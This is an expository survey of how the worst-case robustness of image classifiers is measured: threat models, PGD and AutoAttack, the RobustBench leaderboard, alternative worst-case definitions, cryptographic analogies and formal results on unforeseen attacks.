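# Measuring the worst-case behaviour of machine learning systems beyond the assumed threat model

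## Threat models and worst-case performance

Developers usually judge a machine learning system by its average performance. For example, they train an image classifier, which assigns labels such as "panda" or "stop sign" to pictures, on one set of labelled images. They then measure its accuracy, the percentage of images it labels correctly, on a separate test set. Worst-case performance is how well the system does when somebody chooses the inputs to make it fail, and for many systems it is far lower than the average.

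In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for very small pixel changes that would produce a wrong label. The procedure succeeded for every network and every image they tried, and the altered images, which they called adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals by eye. Random changes did much less harm. On handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% after the researchers added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them. Changes chosen by the procedure, about one sixteenth as large, reduced accuracy to 0%.

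Even a large number of ordinary tests can reveal little about the worst case. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure, but an attacker can search for one instead of relying on chance.

Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "adversarial example". Much of the literature reserves the term for small changes to a natural input, as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still does. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) applies it to any input an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles anything in the test set. The wider definition fits what real attackers do but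 is much harder to test against.

### What a threat model specifies

A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that without one, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute, for instance by swapping the image for a different one.

An attacker may want the model to give any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a particular wrong label (a targeted attack). In malware detection, the attacker usually wants only to have a malicious program classified as harmless. An attacker with white-box access knows the model completely, including its parameters. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs, perhaps a limited number of times. Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, because designs leak and a defence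 that depends on secrecy then fails.

Capabilities are the actions the attacker is permitted, and they cause most of the difficulties in this subject. Gilmer and colleagues also consider who moves first, which threat models often leave unstated. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can collect samples of the attack and train on them. A defender who moves first has to withstand whatever attack comes later, which is far harder.

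### From permitted actions to a number

To turn capabilities into mathematics, researchers define a perturbation set. For an input $x$ and an attack $A$, the set $S_A(x)$ contains every altered version of $x$ that the attacker may submit. With a classifier $f$ and $N$ test inputs $x_i$ whose correct labels are $y_i$, ordinary accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

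where the bracket counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Accuracy under attack is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x'\in S_A(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

The minimum is 0 if the classifier mislabels even one version in the set. The set normally includes the unaltered input, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

Adversarial risk is the average over inputs of the worst result near each input. It is milder than the worst result over all possible inputs, which is failure for any classifier that makes errors. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, explain why researchers use the milder measure. Searching over all inputs would require the correct label for every one, and classifiers are built because nobody has those labels. If the set of allowed changes to each input is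 small enough, every altered version of a panda picture still shows a panda, so the tester already knows the correct label.

An Lp attack is the usual way to keep the set of allowed inputs small. It limits the change to the pixels by a norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers. The limit is called the distortion size, written epsilon. Under the L-infinity norm, no pixel value may change by more than epsilon. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed epsilon, so a large change to one pixel leaves less room for changes to the others.

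L-infinity and L2 limits are closely related threat models, but the limits commonly used on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, each permit attacks that the other forbids. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, which researchers scale to run from 0 to 1. A common L-infinity limit is 8/255, which lets an attacker change every number by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. A common L2 limit is 0.5, which lets an attacker change a single number by 127 steps, far beyond the L-infinity limit. An attacker who changes every number by 8 steps stays within the L-infinity limit but moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 limit.

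### Searching for the worst input

Nobody can compute the minimum by trying every version. With 17 permitted values for each of 3,072 numbers, the L-infinity set for one CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 members. Testers search instead, and the standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from the image or from a random point near it. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how a slight change in each pixel would alter a number measuring how wrong the classifier's output is. It moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, and if the result has left the perturbation set, it pulls it back to the nearest permitted image. For the L-infinity norm the step is

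$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S_A(x)}\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\right)\right)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the pulling back. The gradient requires white-box access.

The same search serves for defence. In adversarial training, developers attack the model during training and teach it the correct labels of the attacked images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this with a fast method that takes a single gradient step. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the idea in its general form, as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

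$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S_A(x)}L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

The attacker looks for the permitted input with the highest loss, and the developer looks for parameters that keep this loss low. How well the training works depends on how well the attacker's search works. At larger distortion sizes, networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against the single-step attack had no resistance to PGD, although the perturbation set was the same. Training against PGD made networks more resistant but reduced their accuracy on unattacked images. On CIFAR-10, the resulting model labelled 87.3% of these images correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training.

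### Why a measured score is an upper limit

A successful attack proves that a classifier mislabels some permitted input, but a failed attack shows only that one search didn't find such an input. Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 images correctly. A weak attack finds misclassified versions of 20 of those 90, so the measured accuracy under attack is 70%. A stronger attack with the same permissions succeeds on 50, which lowers the accuracy to 40%. If 5 of the images broken by the weak attack survive the stronger one, the two attacks together break 55, and the accuracy is 35%. The true worst-case accuracy could be anywhere from zero to 35%, because the tester knows only that two searches failed on the remaining 35 images. Establishing a lower bound above zero requires a proof, for at least one of those images, that no permitted version changes the label.

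The measured accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model fell as the attack changed, even though the model and the perturbation set stayed the same. It was 56.1% against the single-step attack, 50.0% against PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% against PGD with 20 steps.

Uesato and colleagues found a much wider gap when they re-tested published defences with a search that needs no gradient, because it estimates how to change the input from many small trials. Accuracy fell from 75% to below 10% for one CIFAR-10 defence, and from 75% to 0% for a defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These defences had made the inputs that cause wrong answers harder to find, but had not removed them.

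Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of the problem to PGD. Testers had to pick its step size by hand, and a poor choice made the search stall. The usual loss function was also sensitive to scale. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant changes none of its answers, but it can make the computed gradient vanish, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. They combined two repaired versions of PGD with two other attacks into AutoAttack and ran it on more than 50 published models. The robustness score was lower than the published one in all but two cases, and for 13 models it fell by more than 10 percentage points.

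AutoAttack became the standard test of RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues described in *RobustBench* (2020). It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that survived the previous ones, like the pair of attacks in the example above. The leaderboard's L-infinity ranking for CIFAR-10 covers 98 robust models published between 2018 and 2024, according to *VanillaBench* (2026). Even these scores are upper limits on worst-case accuracy. One model's original publication reported 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.50%, and it fell to 7.40% when Croce and colleagues restarted one of the four attacks 30 times instead of running it once.

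The top of the table has the same problem on a smaller scale. In April 2026 the top model on RobustBench, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), had an accuracy of 93.68% on unattacked images and 73.71% under attack. The runner-up was the same model with an extra component. It scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently an improvement, but a stronger attack that replaces unusable gradients with an approximation lowered this to 73.10%, below the score of the model without the component. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, often erase its apparent gains.

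### Inputs outside the set

All of these corrections came from better searches inside a fixed perturbation set. A test can also miss the worst case because the damaging input lies outside the set, and a better search of the set will not find it. This problem is harder because the tester has no list of what else an attacker might try.

The clearest early case is a model for handwritten digits, also by Mądry and colleagues. Its perturbation set allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its accuracy was 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried. Other researchers repeatedly attacked it within those rules and did not break it. Gilmer and colleagues then dropped the limit on the size of the change and required only that the digit stay legible. They changed only background pixels, meaning those more than two steps from any bright part of the digit, and accuracy fell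 to 0%. In another attack, which required no knowledge of the model, they drew a line across the image at a random angle. The median number of attempts before an error was 6.

Neither result counts as a break by the conventions of the field. Carlini and colleagues hold that an attack refutes a defence only if it stays within the defence's declared threat model, though they regard attacks outside it as useful evidence that the defence may have limited practical value. The rule is fair to defenders, who claimed robustness only within that threat model, but it allows a defence to count as unbroken even when an untrained person can defeat it with a drawing program.

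Gilmer and colleagues found little reason to think that real attackers limit themselves to small pixel changes. They sorted attackers by the inputs they are allowed to submit. In the strictest category, an attacker can only make changes that no human could notice. Other attackers only have to preserve some content. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film it off a television, because their viewers do not mind. Some attackers need an input that arouses no suspicion, such as a voice command hidden in an advertisement. A spammer can write a message from scratch as long as it delivers the intended text, and a thief with a stolen phone can hold anything in front of its face-recognition camera. The researchers could name a plausible real case for every category except the strictest. Yet well over fifty papers on defences had used rules closest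 to that category, with Lp limits as a proxy for what humans notice.

They also doubted that Lp limits measure this well. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any Lp norm. They found the usual motivating example, a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car, unconvincing because an attacker who wants the car to miss the sign can knock it over or put a bag on it.

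Carlini and colleagues offer a reasonable defence of the narrow threat model. They call it "highly limited" but value its precision, and they argue that a system which fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. That inference is sound if the realistic attacker can also make small pixel changes, but weaker if the attacker can only hold an object up to a camera. Even where the inference is sound, passing an Lp test doesn't show that a system would withstand realistic attackers.

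Researchers initially hoped that methods developed for Lp attacks would carry over to other kinds. Gilmer and colleagues judged that they had not. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) ran 15 attacks against 16 models in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* and reported that adversarial training gave some protection under threat models it had not targeted. The two findings are compatible because the attacks in that benchmark were all L-infinity or L2 attacks, which are much more alike than a limit on pixel changes and a line drawn across the picture. Benchmarks that keep some known attacks out of training, to represent unforeseen ones, test how far the protection extends.

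Croce and colleagues, the team behind RobustBench, call resistance to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient. They write that a good score on their leaderboard "does not guarantee the safety" of a model in real-world deployment, because the attacks and image corruptions they test may not represent all realistic threats.

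## Defining the worst case when the attacks cannot be listed

Letting the attacker submit any input would cover attacks that nobody has thought of, but it would also make the score useless. In the formula for accuracy under attack, $S_A(x)$ would contain every possible image, so the attacker could replace a picture of a panda with a picture of a stop sign. The classifier would correctly answer "stop sign", but this would count as an error because the label would still be "panda". Any classifier that gives at least two different answers would score zero.

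A fairer rule grades the answer against the correct label of the picture that the attacker actually submitted. Write $O(x')$ for that label. If the attacker may submit any image, worst-case accuracy is

$$\min_{x'}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=O(x')\right]$$

If an attacker can submit any input, worst-case accuracy is 1 for a classifier that never makes a mistake and 0 for every other classifier. As Głuch and Urbanke (2021) point out in *Adversarial Robustness*, an attacker who has found one misclassified input can submit it in place of every other input. A classifier that fails on one image in a billion therefore gets the same score, 0, as one that guesses.

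Finding that one error often takes little skill. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified images until the classifier gets one wrong. It works against every defence they surveyed, because all of them misclassified some ordinary test images. Many defences make the attack easier because they reduce accuracy on such images. Against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, this attacker would need about 8 attempts on average, compared with 21 against a network of the same design after ordinary training. Twitter users with no apparent expertise fooled "Not Hotdog", a phone app that detects hot dogs, with photographs of a granola bar and a traffic cone. On one artificial dataset, an attacker could reliably find errors in models that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs.

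Restricting the attacker raises scores above zero, but the scores then depend on the restriction. Mądry and colleagues' digit model, for example, withstood limited pixel changes but not a repainted background.

### Changes that keep the correct label

An obvious repair is to permit any change that leaves the correct label as it was:

$$S(x)=\{x' : O(x')=O(x)\}$$

Requiring the attacker to preserve the correct label rules out swapping the panda for a stop sign, but the score can still fall to zero, one class at a time. Every picture of a panda has the same correct label, so if the classifier gets one wrong, the attacker may substitute it for all the others. To prevent this, the rule would have to make the attacker preserve more than the label, for example the particular animal in the picture, and somebody would have to decide how much more.

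Somebody also has to supply the labels, and papers differ on how many judges must agree. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) treats $O$ as an oracle that returns either a class or a special mark for inputs with no proper label. In its experiments a panel of people stood in for the oracle, and an altered image counted as having a new label if at least about 70% of the panel agreed on it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles, and an image counted against a model only if every judge gave it the same label. An image on which eight of ten judges agree would therefore have a label only under the 70% rule.

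Leaving out ambiguous images makes the grading fair, because they have no clear right answer. But the evaluation then doesn't measure how a system handles them. A deployed system still has to respond to ambiguous images, and an attacker may prefer to send them.

Human judges are too slow for a search that tries thousands of versions of each image, so researchers use distance instead and assume that a small enough change preserves the label. For this to work exactly, the distance would have to agree with people's judgement. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle (here, the human judge) if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because a program with an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class could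 label every new image correctly by choosing the class of the nearest example.

Ordinary distances are far from aligned. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, while random noise of the same L2 size left the goldfinch visible. A distance limit small enough to exclude the pineapple also excludes many harmless changes that a classifier ought to withstand. A larger limit allows changes that alter the correct label, and a model trained to ignore every change within the limit then misclassifies those images.

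Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. For each of 100 test images, an automated procedure looked for the most similar image of another digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. When each pixel could change by at most 0.3, the panel gave 21% of the altered images a new label. At a limit of 0.4, the panel gave new labels to 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of those the researchers altered by hand. The researchers then tested the images made at 0.4 on a model with a mathematical guarantee that, for 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct answer. The model agreed with the panel on 60% of the automatically altered images and 12% of those altered by hand. The guarantee held, but the model kept giving the original label to images that now showed a different digit.

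Mądry and colleagues' digit model had an accuracy of 89.3% under the same limit of 0.3. A classifier that agreed with the panel would have changed its answer on the 21% of images whose label had changed. The standard formula would have counted each of these changes as an error, so the classifier could not have scored above about 79%. The sample is small, so the figure is rough, but it suggests that a model scoring near 90% at this limit ignores real differences between digits. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, had already reported that classifiers trained to resist Lp attacks were more vulnerable to label-changing alterations than undefended classifiers were.

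### The lowest accuracy over a set of attacks

Because no exact set of label-preserving changes is available, most definitions use a collection of attacks, each with its own perturbation set. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) describes the situation as a game with two sets of attacks. The first, $K$, contains every attack that may occur once the system is in use, and it may be infinite. The second contains the attacks the developer knows about and can use in training. An unforeseen attack is in $K$ but not in the developer's set.

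Two hypothetical models illustrate how much the tester's method of combining results matters. The table gives their accuracy under four attacks and the best accuracy any model could achieve against each attack.

| | Pixel changes | Rotation | Recolouring | Drawn lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0% |
| Model B | 35% | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Best achievable | 70% | 70% | 70% | 40% |

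The most cautious score is the lowest accuracy under any attack in the set:

$$\min_{A\in K}\mathrm{Acc}(f,A)$$

Model A scores 0 and model B scores 35. Dai and colleagues state the same quantity as a maximum error, which is 100% for A and 65% for B. Game theorists similarly measure a strategy's exploitability, which is how much the best possible opponent could win against it.

The minimum score equals the true worst case only if the tester's list includes the most damaging attack. Otherwise it is an upper limit on the worst-case score. If the tester had left out drawn lines, model A would have scored 60 and looked far better than B.

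A more serious objection is that a single extreme attack can decide the result. If the tester adds an attack against which no model can score above 2%, every model's worst-case score will be between 0 and 2%, and the test can hardly distinguish model B from a much better one.

The formula also assumes that the attacker picks one attack and uses it on every image. A real attacker can choose the attack image by image, and the score is then

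$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{A\in K}\;\min_{x'\in S_A(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')=y_i\right]$$

An image now counts as correct only if it survives every attack. Model A still scores 0. The table only narrows Model B's score to between 0 and 35. If the same 35 images in every 100 survive all four attacks, the score stays at 35. But each attack breaks 65 images in every 100, so two attacks could together break all 100, which would bring the score to 0. To calculate the score, the tester needs the results for individual images, which published averages leave out.

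### The mean under a distribution of attackers

If some attacks are rare, it seems excessive to judge a model by the worst of them. The alternative is to weight each attack by how often it occurs. With $\mathcal{P}$ as the distribution of attacks, the score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{A\sim\mathcal{P}}\left[\mathrm{Acc}(f,A)\right]$$

With equal weights, model A scores 45 and model B scores 35, which reverses their ranking under the minimum. The UA2 score of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of held-out attacks on photographs, is an equally weighted mean over eight attacks.

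The ranking depends on the choice to weight attacks equally. If drawn lines make up a share $p$ of all attacks, model A's expected accuracy is $60(1-p)$ and model B's is 35 for any $p$. A is ahead only while $p$ is below 25/60, or about 42%. Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a similar calculation by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, who compared an undefended model with one trained with adversarial logit pairing. The defended model was the better choice only if attackers using the tested attack were present at least 7.1% of the time. A third model was never the best choice at any frequency, although it was more accurate than the defended model on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one. The 7.1% figure is calculated from the defended model's measured accuracy under attack, which is an upper limit. If a stronger search lowered that accuracy, the break-even frequency would rise.

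The mean can mislead because attackers choose their methods after seeing what works. A developer may estimate correctly that drawn lines make up 5% of attacks today and deploy model A on that basis. Once attackers notice that lines always succeed, the share of lines moves towards 100% and A's accuracy falls towards zero. The mean is a reasonable forecast when the frequencies don't respond to the choice of model, as with fog or camera noise. An attack that nobody has invented yet has no measured frequency, so the mean can't account for it.

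### The ratio to the best achievable result

A score of 35% means something different against an easy attack than against one where nothing does better than 40%. Dai and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the best accuracy that any model of the permitted type could reach:

$$100\times\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(f,A)}{\max_{g}\mathrm{Acc}(g,A)}$$

They call this the competitiveness ratio, and a tester can again take either the mean or the minimum over attacks. Model A has a ratio of 85.7 for pixel changes, rotation and recolouring, and 0 for drawn lines. Model B has 50 for the first three and 87.5 for lines. The mean ratio is 64.3 for A and 59.4 for B, and the minimum is 0 for A and 50 for B. Both rankings are the same as before, but A's lead on the mean has shrunk from 10 points to 5. On this scale, A falls behind once lines make up more than about 29% of attacks, compared with 42%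 before.

The ratio also deals with the extreme attack that made the minimum useless. A model that reaches 1.5% under that attack, where the best possible is 2%, scores 75, so the attack no longer gives every model a score near zero.

Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, however, so Dai and colleagues estimate it with adversarial training, which gives the best result known so far. If a new model reaches 70% against drawn lines, where the estimated limit had been 40%, Model B's ratio for lines drops from 87.5 to 50, although B hasn't changed. For an attack that nobody has seen, the ratio can't be calculated because there is no estimate of the best accuracy. A high ratio is also weak evidence of safety, because a model can be close to the best available and still fail on 98% of attacked images.

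### Errors counted only when the system answers

Even an imperfect system can avoid mistakes if it recognises the inputs it can't handle. With abstention, the tester counts an input as a failure only if the system gives a wrong answer:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\;\min_{x'\in S(x_i)}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x')\in\{O(x'),\,\text{abstain}\}\right]$$

Under this rule a tester can remove the limits on the attacker without giving every imperfect system a zero. Brown and colleagues did so in the rules of their contest, which would give attackers full access to the model and let them submit any picture that the judges unanimously labelled a bird or a bicycle. One confident mistake would break the defence. A model that always abstained would never lose, so a defence also had to label 80% of a private set of ordinary images correctly. A guarantee against arbitrary changes that Goldwasser and colleagues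 proved in 2020 likewise depends on abstention.

The definition treats a refusal as harmless. Brown and colleagues give the example of a home assistant that detects a possible request to send a private message. If the recipient is unclear, it can check with the user. A self-driving car that cannot tell whether someone is standing in the road has no comparably harmless option, and an attacker who wants the car to stop can succeed by causing a refusal. The 80% rule does little to prevent such refusals. It applies only to ordinary images, so a model can refuse every unusual one and still win.

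Abstention can also reverse the ranking of models A and B. Suppose A declines to answer on every image with a drawn line, and all other failures by either model are wrong answers. A then gives no wrong answers on images with lines, and gives wrong answers on 40% of images under each of the other attacks. B gives wrong answers on 65% of images under every attack, so A has the better worst case. If A instead answered the images with lines confidently and wrongly, its worst-case error would be 100%.

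### The share of inputs that fail

Accuracy under attack treats an image with one damaging version the same as an image with billions. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, argue that this makes worst-case training too conservative, because a few rare changes account for most of its cost in ordinary accuracy. They propose to ignore failures that make up less than a chosen share of the permitted changes. Let $\delta$ be a random change drawn from a distribution $r$ and let $\rho$ be the tolerated share. Their score is

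$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\Pr_{\delta\sim r}\left(f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\right)\geq 1-\rho\right]$$

With $\rho$ at 0.01, an image counts as correct if the classifier gives the right label for at least 99% of random changes.

To train for this, Robey and colleagues minimise the average loss over the worst share $\rho$ of changes. Financial analysts call this average the conditional value at risk and use it to measure how bad the worst outcomes of an investment are. For a loss $\ell$ it can be computed as

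$$\inf_{\alpha}\left\{\alpha+\frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim r}\left[\max(\ell-\alpha,\,0)\right]\right\}$$

The training procedure draws random changes for each image, finds the loss threshold $\alpha$ that separates the worst share of them from the rest, and adjusts the model to reduce the losses above $\alpha$. This takes much less computation than adversarial training.

Their results on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, contain the best objection to the definition.

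| Training method | Accuracy on unattacked images | Images correct for at least 99% of random changes | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 84.38% | 82.32% | 47.07% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The new method protected best against random changes and barely reduced accuracy on ordinary images. Against an attacker who searches for harmful changes, the model did no better than one without any defence. A developer can recover some accuracy under attack by choosing a smaller value of $\rho$, with the usual loss of accuracy on ordinary images.

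A theorem in the same paper helps to explain the gap. It considers two bell-shaped classes of points in $d$ dimensions and changes of limited L2 size. For any tolerance above zero, the accuracy given up for probabilistic robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$, but at a tolerance of exactly zero it doesn't shrink. Robey and colleagues present this as an advantage, since robustness to nearly all changes then requires giving up almost no accuracy in high dimensions. This happens because a random change in high dimensions hardly moves a point towards the other class, whereas an attacker moves it directly towards that class.

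The definition therefore suits failures that arise by chance. If one in a thousand of the possible drawn lines makes model A fail on each image, A scores 0% under attack and 100% with a tolerance of 1%. Even on an image at the 1% limit, an attacker who knows nothing about the model and tries 100 random changes has a 63% chance of finding a failure. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the case for probabilistic robustness as a compromise between average-case and worst-case training. The PGD results suggest that it falls some way short of worst-case robustness.

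Olivier and Raj (2023), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, also count failures but keep an attacker in the test. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the damaging changes around every image. Its accuracy under attack is 0%, the same as with no defence, although it might help where attackers can't control their changes precisely. Their measure, adversarial sparsity, is the size of the region that an attacker must search before finding a damaging change. The tester starts with a small random region $\Delta^{m}$ of the permitted changes and enlarges it until PGD, confined to the region, succeeds:

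$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\{m : \Delta^{m}\text{ contains a change that breaks } f \text{ at } x\}\right]$$

For L2 attacks, the region is a cone around a random direction, and $m$ is the cone's angle. For L-infinity attacks, the tester fixes a random pattern of increases and decreases, and $m is how many of the 3,072 numbers the attacker may reset. If damaging patterns were scattered at random, each extra number the attacker needed to be able to reset would mean there were roughly half as many damaging patterns.

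On an undefended CIFAR-10 model, the attacker had to turn only about 10 degrees from a random direction to break a vulnerable image. On adversarially trained models, the angle was about 30 degrees or more. Sparsity also differed between defences that all had 0% accuracy under strong attacks. With JPEG compression of the input, an L-infinity attacker had to control 81 numbers on average instead of 57, so the compression had removed some damaging changes. It gave no such benefit against L2 attacks.

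Sparsity reflects the number of damaging changes only if they are spread fairly evenly. If every change that brightens one pixel breaks the model, half of all changes are damaging, but an attacker who starts in the other half may have to search a large region. The measure is also hard to use for ranking strong models. Olivier and Raj compute it only on images that can be attacked successfully, and the images that are easy to defend have usually dropped out of that set for a better model. Among robust models, higher accuracy therefore often came with lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that accuracy should probably remain the main measure for strong defences.

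*Motivating the Rules of the Game* records a disagreement between its authors about whether the volume of failures matters. The main text presents the intuition that a classifier with errors in a larger part of the input space should be easier to attack. Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in a separate passage. The single-step gradient attack goes to one particular point near each image, and although that point has zero volume, the attack finds an error there with very high probability on most undefended models. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The CIFAR-10 results above support him, at least for attackers with white-box access.

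### The attacker's costs

If ease of attack is what matters, a tester can limit what the attacker spends instead of what the attacker does. With a budget $c$, counted in attempts, computing time or money, the score is

$$\min_{A\,:\,\mathrm{cost}(A)\leq c}\mathrm{Acc}(f,A)$$

The minimum covers every affordable attack, including those that nobody has invented. An older measure, which Carlini and colleagues describe, treats distance as the price. It is the average size of the smallest change that causes an error:

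$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x'\,:\,f(x')\neq y}D(x,x')\right]$$

This measure needs no fixed limit on distortion, but it keeps the problem that distance is a poor guide to what an image shows.

Budgets reflect how companies already protect some systems. According to Gilmer and colleagues, developers of statistical malware detectors often assume that a motivated attacker can fool the detectors, and use them where attackers have little financial reason to try. A social media site may ban a user after one forbidden upload, which leaves the attacker few chances to experiment. Suppose drawn lines need six attempts per image to reduce model A's accuracy to zero, and each of the other attacks needs only one. On a site that allows five attempts, A's worst-case accuracy is 60% and B's is 35%. An attacker with a second account gets ten attempts, which reduces A's worst-case accuracy to zero.

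As the second account shows, an attacker may have more resources than the developer thinks. Testers can only measure the effort that known attacks require, and an easier attack may appear at any time. An attacker who has found an error can often reuse it or pass it on, so the effort behind the first success may be a poor guide to the effort needed for later ones. Theoretical results exist for attackers with limited queries or computing time, but Głuch and Urbanke note that these results establish security only for some artificial data distributions.

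### The comparison with cryptography

Cryptographers can't list their attackers' methods either, yet they have a workable definition of the worst case. They limit the attacker's computing power and demand security against every algorithm within that limit. In outline, for every attacker $A$ whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length $n$ of the secret key,

$$\Pr\left[A\text{ succeeds}\right]\leq\mathrm{negl}(n)$$

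where $\mathrm{negl}(n)$ is a quantity that eventually shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in $n$. Testing could never establish this. Cryptographers assume that some mathematical problem, such as factoring very large numbers, is hard. They then prove that anyone who broke the system could also solve that problem.

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works. The same is true of encryption. But cryptographers can define a successful attack exactly, for example as forging a signature that the verification program accepts, whereas an attack on a classifier succeeds only if people would have given a different label. Cryptographers can also lengthen the key, which adds little computation for users and a great deal for attackers, while developers of image classifiers have no comparable setting to adjust.

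Keeping the secret in a key also lets the defender publish everything else. Carlini and colleagues consider a secret legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system. New random numbers that a classifier draws for each input meet both conditions, but a fixed random vector added to its outputs fails the second, because an attacker can recover the vector by comparing the outputs with the expected ones.

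Głuch and Urbanke try to bring the cryptographic approach to machine learning. They put no limit on how the attacker may change an input. They define a strong attacker as one who produces errors in the same proportions as they would occur in ordinary data, which prevents the attacker from submitting the same mistake every time. A defender can't block such an attacker by looking for a telltale pattern, since the errors have nothing in common except that the classifier gets them wrong. The defender instead trains on the errors. Głuch and Urbanke prove, for a simplified setting, that the classifier either becomes accurate or reaches a point where the attacker can no longer produce errors in those proportions.

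Their security depends on the task being hard for the attacker to learn. An attacker who can train a nearly perfect classifier $g$ only has to look for inputs on which $g$ and the defender's classifier $f$ disagree, because these include almost all of $f$'s errors. A limit on computing power therefore protects $f$ only if it also stops the attacker from learning the task much better than the defender did. In image classification, people can already do the task, so an attacker can usually tell whether the classifier's answer is wrong by looking at the picture.

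## What has been proved about unknown adversaries

Tests can only lower the estimate of a system's worst-case accuracy. Establishing a lower bound requires a proof, and a proof about unknown attackers has to assume something about them or about the data. The main results date from 2019 to 2022 and differ mostly in what they assume the defender knows.

### An attacker with more options than the training attack

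*Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) gave a formal definition of "unforeseen attack", a phrase researchers had until then used loosely. Let $S(x)$ be the perturbation set that the developer trains against and $T(x)$ the attacker's. The attacker is unforeseen if $T(x)$ strictly contains $S(x)$ for almost every input $x$, so the attacker can make every change the developer prepared for and others as well. If $T(x)$ lies inside $S(x)$, the attacker is foreseen, and the model's error against $T$ cannot be higher than its error against $S$.

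The definition is narrower than the usual sense of the phrase because it excludes an attacker who rotates images but makes none of the pixel changes seen in training. Dai and colleagues therefore test each new attack together with the training attack and count an image as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both. This seems reasonable, since an attacker who learns a new method can normally still use the old one.

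For a classifier $f$ and a perturbation set $N$, let $L_N(f)$ be the expected loss when the attacker picks the worst version of each input in $N(x)$. The developer can measure $\hat{L}_S(f)$, the average of this loss over the training examples, but wants to know $L_T(f)$. Subtracting and adding $L_S(f)$ splits the difference in two:

$$L_T(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)=\left[L_S(f)-\hat{L}_S(f)\right]+\left[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\right]$$

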